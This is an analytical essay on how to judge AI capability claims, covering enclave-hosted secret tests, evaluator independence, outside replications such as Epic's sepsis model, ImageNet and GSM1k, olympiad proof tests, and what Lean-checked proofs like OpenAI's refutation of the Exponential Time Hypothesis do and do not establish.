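Running a hidden test in an enclave prevents the most obvious leak, because the developer no longer gets a copy of the test. An evaluator could then use the same questions for years on models from competing companies, without any of those companies collecting the questions.

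Running the test in an enclave could also rule out secret human help, which the organisers of the mathematical olympiad could not check for. The enclave's software disables the keyboard, screen and remote login, so nobody can give the model a hint during the test. The approved code would also be a precise record of the harness, including the number of attempts. Both benefits depend on the evaluator being able to read the code, so the pilot only partly achieved them.

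A signed measurement of the software does not prove that the tested weights are the ones customers get. The version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize tested, for example, was never released. The Cambridge design includes a hash of the weights in the signed result and publishes it in a permanent log, so users who later run the model in an enclave can check that it is the one that earned the score. The developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too, which is unrealistic at the prototype's prices.

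Developers can also still practise for the test, because an enclave hides only the particular questions in it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes these from two other things an evaluator might hide: the ability the test is meant to measure and the kind of questions it draws on. MLCommons publishes AILuminate's hazard categories, so a company can train its model on thousands of similar requests without ever seeing one from the test. This training may actually make the model safer, but its score could still overstate how well it handles dangers outside those categories.

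Encryption can't fix a poorly defined test, and it may make mistakes harder to find. Bean and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they reviewed tested abstract qualities, such as "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Because Google could not see the prompts or responses, it could not point out an ambiguous prompt or challenge an unfair judgement. FrontierMath's faulty problems went uncorrected for a long time even though more people could look at them. A sensible compromise would be to let a second outside evaluator review the questions and the judging.

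### Access and evidence

Enclaves are one of several ways to give outsiders more access. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise on 12 September 2026. Later that month, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

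The distinction in its title also applies to the pilot. Access lets an evaluator examine a model, but the public has evidence only when the evaluator reports its findings and methods in enough detail for others to judge. A company can truthfully announce that three respected organisations tested its model, and many readers will assume the model did well even if nobody has published a score.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make evaluators inside companies credible. They should have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, results and kind of access. Disclosing access is important because it can be narrower than promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good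 Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and thinks the assessors well chosen, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Even under good rules, evaluators have a reason to please the developer, because it decides whom to invite next time. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's own independence standard can't deal with this. An enclave doesn't remove the pressure, because the developer has to approve every run and can refuse the next one. Developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing to a series of tests in advance and leaving the evaluator free to publish every result.

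## How often do claims shrink when outsiders test them?

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGo are famous because they passed their tests, so they can't show how often AI claims fail. Better evidence comes from studies that compare a developer's reported result with an outside result, or scores on an old benchmark with scores on newly written questions. Many found a drop, some found none, and a few outside results were better than the developer's.

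A score can drop in outside testing for three reasons. The original figure may be inflated, for example by contamination. The new test may cover different people or harder questions. Or the outsiders may fail to draw out the system's full ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation, perhaps because their harness cuts off its answers. Harder questions and under-elicitation can lower a score even if the developer measured correctly.

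### Epic's hospital models

An older example comes from medicine. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alarm setting they examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 66 cases of sepsis, it would catch 22, miss 44 and raise about 160 false alarms.

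Even so, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as a clue, but a doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging cases the doctor already suspects. Epic's figure may have been accurate for its own definition, but the Michigan result was a better guide to whether the model gave hospitals the early warning they wanted.

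*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients. The table compares the studies' results with Epic's. The last row comes from a newer study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

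| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Sepsis (second version) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 1 |

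Differences between patients explain some of the gaps. Three of the seven readmission results came from Swiss hospitals, cancer patients and people receiving antibiotics as outpatients. The other four, from ordinary American hospital patients, ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, which is close to Epic's 0.73. The end-of-life model scored 0.82 on a general group aged 65 or older, which is still well below Epic's 0.89. It scored only 0.71 and 0.73 on cancer patients, probably because it is harder to rank people by risk when all of them are seriously ill.

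The second sepsis model performed about as well in outside tests as Epic had said, or better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model's AUROC was slightly below Epic's range in one system, within it in another and above it in two, and it beat the first version in all four. The conditions were favourable because each hospital had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. Even with a good AUROC, only 13% to 26% of the model's alarms were correct when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases.

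Results in the study also varied widely by hospital. The model's first version scored 0.65 in one of the four systems and 0.84 in another, although the researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere. A single outside test at either place would have been misleading.

### Leakage in scientific papers

Scientists who use machine learning also make claims about their models, and other researchers have found flaws in many of these claims. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that together found data leakage in 294 papers. Leakage means that a model's test score benefits from information the model wouldn't have in real use. Contamination is one form. Another occurs when a model predicts high blood pressure partly from whether a patient takes drugs for it.

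Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models were much better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so each influenced the other. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better. This is strong evidence that the original claims were inflated, because the task and the models stayed the same.

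By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Twenty of the reviews on the list state how many papers they examined. Together, they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%.

Researchers tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble, and the share of flawed papers ranged from 15% in one review to 100% in two others, so we can't conclude from this list that half of all AI claims are inflated. The list also counts papers with a flaw, whether or not their results shrank, and a flawed paper can still reach a correct conclusion. But most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they probably missed some errors.

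### New photographs for ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a program has to name the object in a photograph. By 2019, researchers had been tuning programs on the same test images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every program did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On new images for CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with small pictures, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

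Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

drop = effect of tuning to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance could explain only about one point, because the new test was so large. To separate tuning from difficulty, they compared many programs from different years. On ImageNet, a program's accuracy on the new images was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A program that scored 60% on the old images would score 46.4% on the new ones, a loss of 13.6 points, while one that scored 80% would score 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points. If the later, better programs had improved mainly by fitting the old test images, they should have lost more points than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

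*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new images were harder. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by showing each photograph to about ten people, asking whether it fitted its label, and choosing new photographs with the same levels of agreement as the old ones. But ten answers are a noisy measure, and most candidate photographs came from an unfiltered web search, so their high scores were often due to chance. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check, so their high scores were more often accurate.

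When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of the programs' 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new test had made the programs look much worse than they were, even though the researchers who built it were careful and weren't trying to make them look bad.

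### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did more to show that its old and new questions were equally hard. It tested whether language models had memorised GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. People at the company Scale AI wrote a new set, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from a language model.

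Other people then tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder. Two older language models that could not have seen GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets.

Scores fell by up to about 8 points on the new problems compared with GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both sets. Models with larger drops also tended to be more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop. The claims shrank but did not collapse, as Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than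 half of the new problems.

The study separates the three causes unusually well. The checks on difficulty make harder questions an unlikely explanation. Under-elicitation is also unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues ran the models on both sets of problems themselves, using the same harness. Its default settings would have cut off some models' reasoning after 256 tokens, so they raised the limit to 1,000. If they had kept the default limit and compared their scores on the new problems with the developers' published scores on GSM8k, the cut-off answers would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

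### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In early 2025, developers were reporting scores that rivalled those of the best students on AIME, an exam that asks only for final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether models could also write proofs, using the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced judges marked each answer out of 7. The judges did not know which model had written an answer, except for five models that the team added later and could not fully anonymise.

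Seven of the eleven models in the final version of the study scored below 5%. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 of 42 points, at a total cost of $228. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May scored highest, with 12.6 points, or 30%. The models' answers were almost always written as if the problem had been solved, whereas students usually know when they have failed.

The AIME scores could still be accurate, because Petrov and colleagues tested a different skill. Their results show that readers couldn't infer from a high score on final answers that a model could write proofs. Someone who had let another AI mark the proofs might have missed this, since OpenAI's o3-mini gave the model QwQ 23.8 points for work that the human judges scored at 1.2.

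Newer models soon made the result out of date. In July 2025, four months after the exam, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned 35 of 42 points at the international olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the testing site MathArena, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the March 2026 USAMO. GPT-5.5 came out after that exam, so its score is slightly weaker evidence. MathArena used three AI judges and then had people review every solution, though on the two geometry problems the reviewers relied on the AI judges to find errors.

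A blind test with a negative result can be correct and still mislead people a year later. Petrov and colleagues accurately measured models that existed in spring 2025, but anyone who cited their work in 2026 as evidence that AI can't write olympiad proofs was wrong. Papers also disagree about the best score among models available before the problems became public. *Proof or Bluff?* includes Gemini 2.5 Pro in that group, with about 25%, while *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score just below 5%.

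### Reruns of current models

MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, regularly tests new models on recent problems. It uses the developer's recommended settings and runs each model four times on each benchmark. Whenever possible, it first tries to reproduce the developer's published scores. If it can't, it holds back its own results until it has explained the difference or fixed the problem.

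This guards well against under-elicitation, but it can also hide some gaps. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score will look for a mistake, while one who gets the expected score may not, even if two errors cancelled out. *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't report how often the first attempt failed to match, which would be the most useful number for estimating how often claims shrink.

MathArena has also given models' proofs to the official judges of two university contests. The Miklós Schweitzer judges didn't know that an AI had written any of the solutions. The Putnam judges knew which solutions came from AI, but not which model had produced them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, run with a harness for checking and improving proofs, scored 86% on the Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

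The same models did much worse on other fresh tasks. In one test, MathArena alters results from recent research papers so that they are false, then asks a model to prove them. A model passes if it points out the error or reports that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the olympiad, passed 38% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 72%. A developer could truthfully advertise the olympiad score, but a mathematician who relied on that score would still receive many confident proofs of false statements.

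### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates released models and compares its findings with what the developers reported. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model with public weights. According to Digital Today, the evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

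The six-month difference doesn't show that DeepSeek inflated its scores, because CAISI used different benchmarks, some of them unpublished. DeepSeek may have trained on public test questions or reported the benchmarks that suited its model, or CAISI may have used a harness that didn't suit it. If CAISI reran DeepSeek's own benchmarks and got the same scores, the choice of tests would account for the gap, while lower scores would mean either inflation or a difference in how the two ran the model. The cause of o3's drop from 25% to 10% on FrontierMath is also uncertain, because both the model and the selection of problems had changed.

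CAISI also works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which is a reason to check its methods. But some of its findings were favourable to DeepSeek. It called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were closer to the developer's claims. Z.ai had called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model overall when it came out, though behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

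### Why there is no overall rate

Nobody has measured how often AI claims shrink when outsiders test them. That would require drawing a random sample from a list of claims and having outsiders test each one under the developer's stated conditions. Most claims probably never get an outside test, since Reuel and colleagues seldom found more than one party reporting a result.

The claims that outsiders test aren't typical. Outsiders prefer to test important systems and surprising results, and some look for errors. A finding that a famous product falls short is also easier to publish than one that it works as advertised. These biases would make claims seem to shrink more often than they do. However, developers can refuse access to systems they have doubts about, which would have the opposite effect.

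Patel and colleagues come closest to a fair sample, because they searched for every published outside test of Epic's models, whatever the result. With the second sepsis model added, outside results were clearly below Epic's figures for three of seven models. Even if these seven were a random sample of all AI claims, the true share of claims that shrink could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. They are also all hospital models from one company, so they provide little evidence about how often a language model's advertised score will hold up.

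## Which features made these claims trustworthy?

Since nobody knows how often AI capability claims fail, readers have to judge each claim by the test behind it. The tests behind the best-known confirmed claims had little in common. The table compares them on seven features and, for contrast, includes o3's score on FrontierMath, which OpenAI measured itself.

| Feature | AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 | AlphaGo against Lee | o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | o3 on FrontierMath | DeepMind, 2025 olympiad | OpenAI, 2025 olympiad |
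|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside organiser | Yes | No | Yes | No | Exam and marking | Exam only |
| Tasks fixed beforehand | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks unseen by the developer | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge blind to the contestant | Yes | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not reported | No |
| Public can check the judging | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Mostly |
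| Rivals under the same rules | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Later access for others | To a similar version | To the game records | No | No | To the proofs | To the proofs |

No result has every feature. AlphaFold 2 comes closest, but the CASP organisers added target T1100 after the experiment had begun. DeepMind's staff also changed versions of the program during the experiment and adjusted a few predictions by hand, so the program DeepMind released was not exactly what they had used.

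The AlphaGo match lacked several of these features, including an outside organiser, but it is still convincing because the moves were public and the referee had almost nothing to decide.

It is better to judge a test by asking how a false claim could still pass than by counting the test's features, because each feature rules out a different way. For example, rivals' results show whether the test was simply easy, and later access to the system lets outsiders check that it works without its developer's help.

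### How much a test should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a true claim passes / chance that a false claim passes)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If developers are twice as likely to announce such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the announcement doubles the odds to 0.86, which is a 46% chance.

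Suppose instead the reader learns that the system passed a test that 85% of true claims and 2% of false ones pass. The odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 42.5, to 18.2 to 1, so the reader should be 95% sure of it.

Even a small risk of cheating makes passing a test much weaker evidence. If there is a 5% chance that the answers leaked without anyone noticing, and any system with the answers passes, then false claims pass 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%, of the time, more than three times the 2% rate without leaks. The reader's confidence in a claim that passes drops from 95% to about 84%.

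Stopping false claims from passing raises confidence in a passing claim far more than helping true claims pass. If every true claim passed, rather than 85%, that confidence would rise by less than one percentage point.

The 2% is the hardest number to estimate. One guide is whether a test has ever disappointed people who expected to pass. CASP did in 2024, when its results didn't support the claim that deep learning had solved RNA structure. Quanta Magazine describes an older example, a 1987 speech benchmark from the US military's research agency on which leading AI did no better than simple statistical methods.

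### Why T1100 mattered so much

More ordinary CASP targets could not have removed the suspicion of a leak. Each additional success makes luck less plausible, but a team that had stolen the answers would succeed on those targets too. With the numbers above, even if there were enough targets to rule out luck completely, a reader could be only about 88% sure that the claim was true.

T1100 was different because no laboratory had solved the structure, so there was no answer to steal. If a good system would succeed on such a hard protein only half the time, and a bad one 2% of the time whether or not it had cheated elsewhere, then a success multiplies the odds that the system is good by another 25.

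The leak matters even more to someone who starts out doubtful. There were good reasons for doubt in 2020. Lupas and colleagues recall that progress in CASP had largely stalled between its fifth and twelfth rounds, and describe the first AlphaFold's performance in 2018 as more incremental than transformational. The table also includes a reader who at first gives the claim only a 5% chance.

| Evidence | Starting from 30% | Starting from 5% |
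|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 46% | 10% |
| Test that can't leak | 95% | 69% |
| Test with a 5% chance of a leak | 84% | 40% |
| The same test, plus a success on an unsolved target | 99% | 94% |

In the third row, the doubtful reader should give a leak a 44% chance, slightly more than the 40% for a genuine success. Nick Grishin, the assessor who said that group 427 had either nearly solved the problem or cheated, took a similar position. His suspicion was reasonable, because few people had thought such a result possible.

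### Pairs of tests that differ in one feature

Ideally, evaluators would test the same system twice and change one feature of the test. Nobody did this for the famous cases, but some pairs of results come close.

OpenAI announced o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath in the same month. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-1 test on tasks that OpenAI was not supposed to have seen, while OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, on problems it owned. The released o3 scored lower on both when outsiders tested it.

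The two falls were similar in size. The FrontierMath score fell from 25% to 10%, which cut the odds of solving a problem by a factor of 3. On ARC-AGI-1, the odds fell by a factor of 2.8 from the cheaper December run to the released model's medium setting, and by about 6 from the expensive run. If access to the problems had greatly inflated the FrontierMath score, the odds would probably have fallen clearly more on FrontierMath than on ARC-AGI-1.

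This comparison is rough because grid puzzles and research-level mathematics are very different tasks, the two tests used different harnesses, and Epoch AI's selection of problems differed from OpenAI's. The more reliable lesson is that ARC Prize could be confident afterwards that the model had changed, because it had its own December and April results to compare. Epoch AI had only OpenAI's number for December, so it couldn't separate the possible causes.

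The two olympiad entries are easier to compare. The main difference was that official coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI chose its own markers. DeepMind also gave its model hints, but these don't affect whether the proofs are correct.

Official marking made DeepMind's score more trustworthy on the day of the announcement, but it made less difference once both companies had published their proofs. It still matters for the exact score, which depends on a confidential scheme for partial credit. Two entries are too few to show how often markers chosen by a company are too generous.

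AlphaGo's two matches suggest that, for a game with clear rules, a complete public record is worth more than an independent referee. Its private match against Fan Hui had an independent referee and its public match against Lee Sedol did not, yet people had to take less on trust about the public match. We can't judge the program's strength from this comparison, because Lee was a far better player than Fan and AlphaGo had improved between the matches.

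The best-controlled comparison comes from Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and got scores 17 points apart. Only luck could have caused that difference, so a developer could inflate its score by entering several copies and publishing only the best result. This supports requiring developers to publish every attempt, a feature missing from the first table. Lee's match met this requirement in practice, but the 2025 olympiad did not.

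### When nobody needs to be blind

Blinding protects a score from people who could bias it. Their bias matters much less when anyone can check the answer itself. For example, if a known fraud claims to have found two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to see whether the claim is true.

Checks of mathematical proofs in Lean come close to blind, independent tests. A program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. An author can still leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, so careful reviewers reject proofs that do either.

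On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero.

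Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a constant in the exponent and a less important factor, it is

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. This contradicts the hypothesis.

The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result and found it correct for a bound that still grows more slowly than any 2^(*cn*), which is all a refutation requires. ETH is therefore false, even though OpenAI wrote the proof and chose when to announce it.

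Other researchers have since made the result easier to understand. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another simplification a month later. Anthropic also released a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with its own Lean proof. One correct proof settles the mathematics, but Anthropic's paper is evidence that more than one company has a model capable of such work.

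Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that Anthropic used instances of the same models to write and review its Lean proof. This would be a serious weakness if the models' approval were the only evidence, but the proof was also checked by Lean's kernel, which is an ordinary program and not a copy of Claude. The models' judgement does matter when asking whether the Lean proof matches the printed one, because Anthropic acknowledges that AI models made that comparison.

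### How a Lean check can mislead

A Lean check confirms that a formal statement follows from Lean's rules. Readers still have to make sure this is the statement they care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, gives a small example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

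For advanced theorems, even the statement can be very long. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To know what the program proved, a reader needs definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author thinks the best evidence by far that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false.

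A large proof is also harder to recheck. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The author would not comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, so the chance of error isn't quite zero. These problems are reasons to do the checks rather than dismiss them, and outsiders can do all of them without knowing how the model works.

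Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The Lean proof may then be correct even though the written one contains a mistake. Their examples include OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They argue that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

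They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics and translate it faithfully. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a Lean proof as a review of the accompanying paper, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem as long as the formal statement is right.

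### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows why it matters exactly what Lean has checked. The company posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on the same construction. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, one of them only to correct a citation.

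About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals had the same cause, and a single error would probably have fallen among the manuscripts without Lean code, which were the majority, even if Lean caught nothing. The better argument for Lean is that its kernel rejects any proof that depends on a step with a sign error.

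Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code didn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise.

### What a correct proof leaves unverified

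A proof shows that someone or something solved a problem, but it doesn't confirm which system solved it or under what conditions, and a capability claim includes both.

Human help is the clearest example, because a finished proof would look the same if a mathematician had suggested the decisive idea, chosen a promising approach or stopped the model from pursuing a bad one. OpenAI's manuscripts name only the company as author, which makes such help hard to investigate. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual in mathematics and thinks the company deliberately kept its mathematicians anonymous. He also quotes OpenAI's figure of three hours for the average time the models spent on each result. Outsiders couldn't check that figure either, because OpenAI hadn't released the model, as Constantin points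 out in *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

A correct proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It published results on 372 groups of them, or about 9%, and some of those results were only partial progress. Most developers don't give the total, which let readers see that the model usually failed. But confirming the rate would again require a blind test, in which someone runs the model on a list of problems chosen in advance.

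Novelty needs separate evidence too. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Lean could have checked every one of those proofs without revealing that they were old. Novelty is much less in doubt for the 3-SAT result, because the hypothesis was so central to computer science that an earlier published refutation could hardly have gone unnoticed.

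Finally, a true theorem may matter less in practice than its headline suggests. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every combination of values unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The result overturns a central assumption of theoretical computer science, but no computer will ever solve a 3-SAT problem faster by running the algorithm.

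### What a sound score leaves unproved

Scores have a similar limit, because a secret, independent and correctly marked test can still have poor construct validity and measure the wrong thing.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a series of steps in which researchers start with an ability, such as reasoning, choose tasks to represent it, choose how to score them, and use the score to make a claim about the ability. The features in the first table mostly protect the scoring and do little to ensure that the tasks represent the ability.

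In the review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About 41% defined the ability being tested in a way that most researchers would accept, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 35% compared their results with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 31% with a more realistic setting.

Benchmarks can also test abilities they weren't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed required answers in a particular format, so a model might know the answer but lose the point for a formatting error. The review also gives the example of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that requires reading comprehension, arithmetic and logical reasoning. A model could fail a question because of any one of these. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics,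 but want more justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

The review covers only papers from leading conferences, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies use. One expert judged most of the papers. In a sample of 46 papers judged by two experts, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion that many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity.

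AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGo met this standard easily, because the test task was almost identical to the claimed ability. Biologists want to know where a protein's atoms are, and CASP measures how well a program predicts those positions. A Go match measures whether a program can win at Go.

The gap is wider for o3. ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system adapts to new problems, but its coloured-grid puzzles are only a proxy for that. When ARC Prize announced o3's scores, it also reported that a large combination of low-compute contest programs could score 81% on its private tasks, and that simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. Nobody would call those programs generally adaptable. Even with the most compute, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find straightforward. The score was accurate, and o3 was clearly much better at the puzzles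 than earlier language models, but the test alone could not show how much better it had become at adapting in general.

### The case against blanket distrust

The confirmed results are strong evidence against assuming, as some people do, that every AI announcement is hype. The best argument against this assumption doesn't depend on trusting any of the original tests.

In each famous case, other people's systems later matched the result. An automatic server outside DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on new proteins in 2024, free Go programs became stronger than any professional, and several companies' models now score above o3 on ARC-AGI-1. If the original claims had rested on leaked answers or hidden human help, we would have no reason to expect all these later results. The cases also involved different developers, fields and kinds of test, so no single flaw could explain all the results.

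Distrusting a claim can also be a mistake. Before AlphaGo played Lee, professionals gave it a 5 to 10% chance in each game. They knew far more about Go than almost anyone and were still badly wrong. A biologist who dismissed AlphaFold 2 as marketing in 2020 would have missed a tool that let colleagues interpret ten-year-old data. In the test of school mathematics with new questions, the leading companies' models did about as well as they had on the public ones, whereas someone who expected every score to be inflated would have predicted a drop.

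### The case that these are selected survivors

The opposing argument is that the famous claims were true but are weak evidence about other claims, because people remember the famous ones for having passed their tests.

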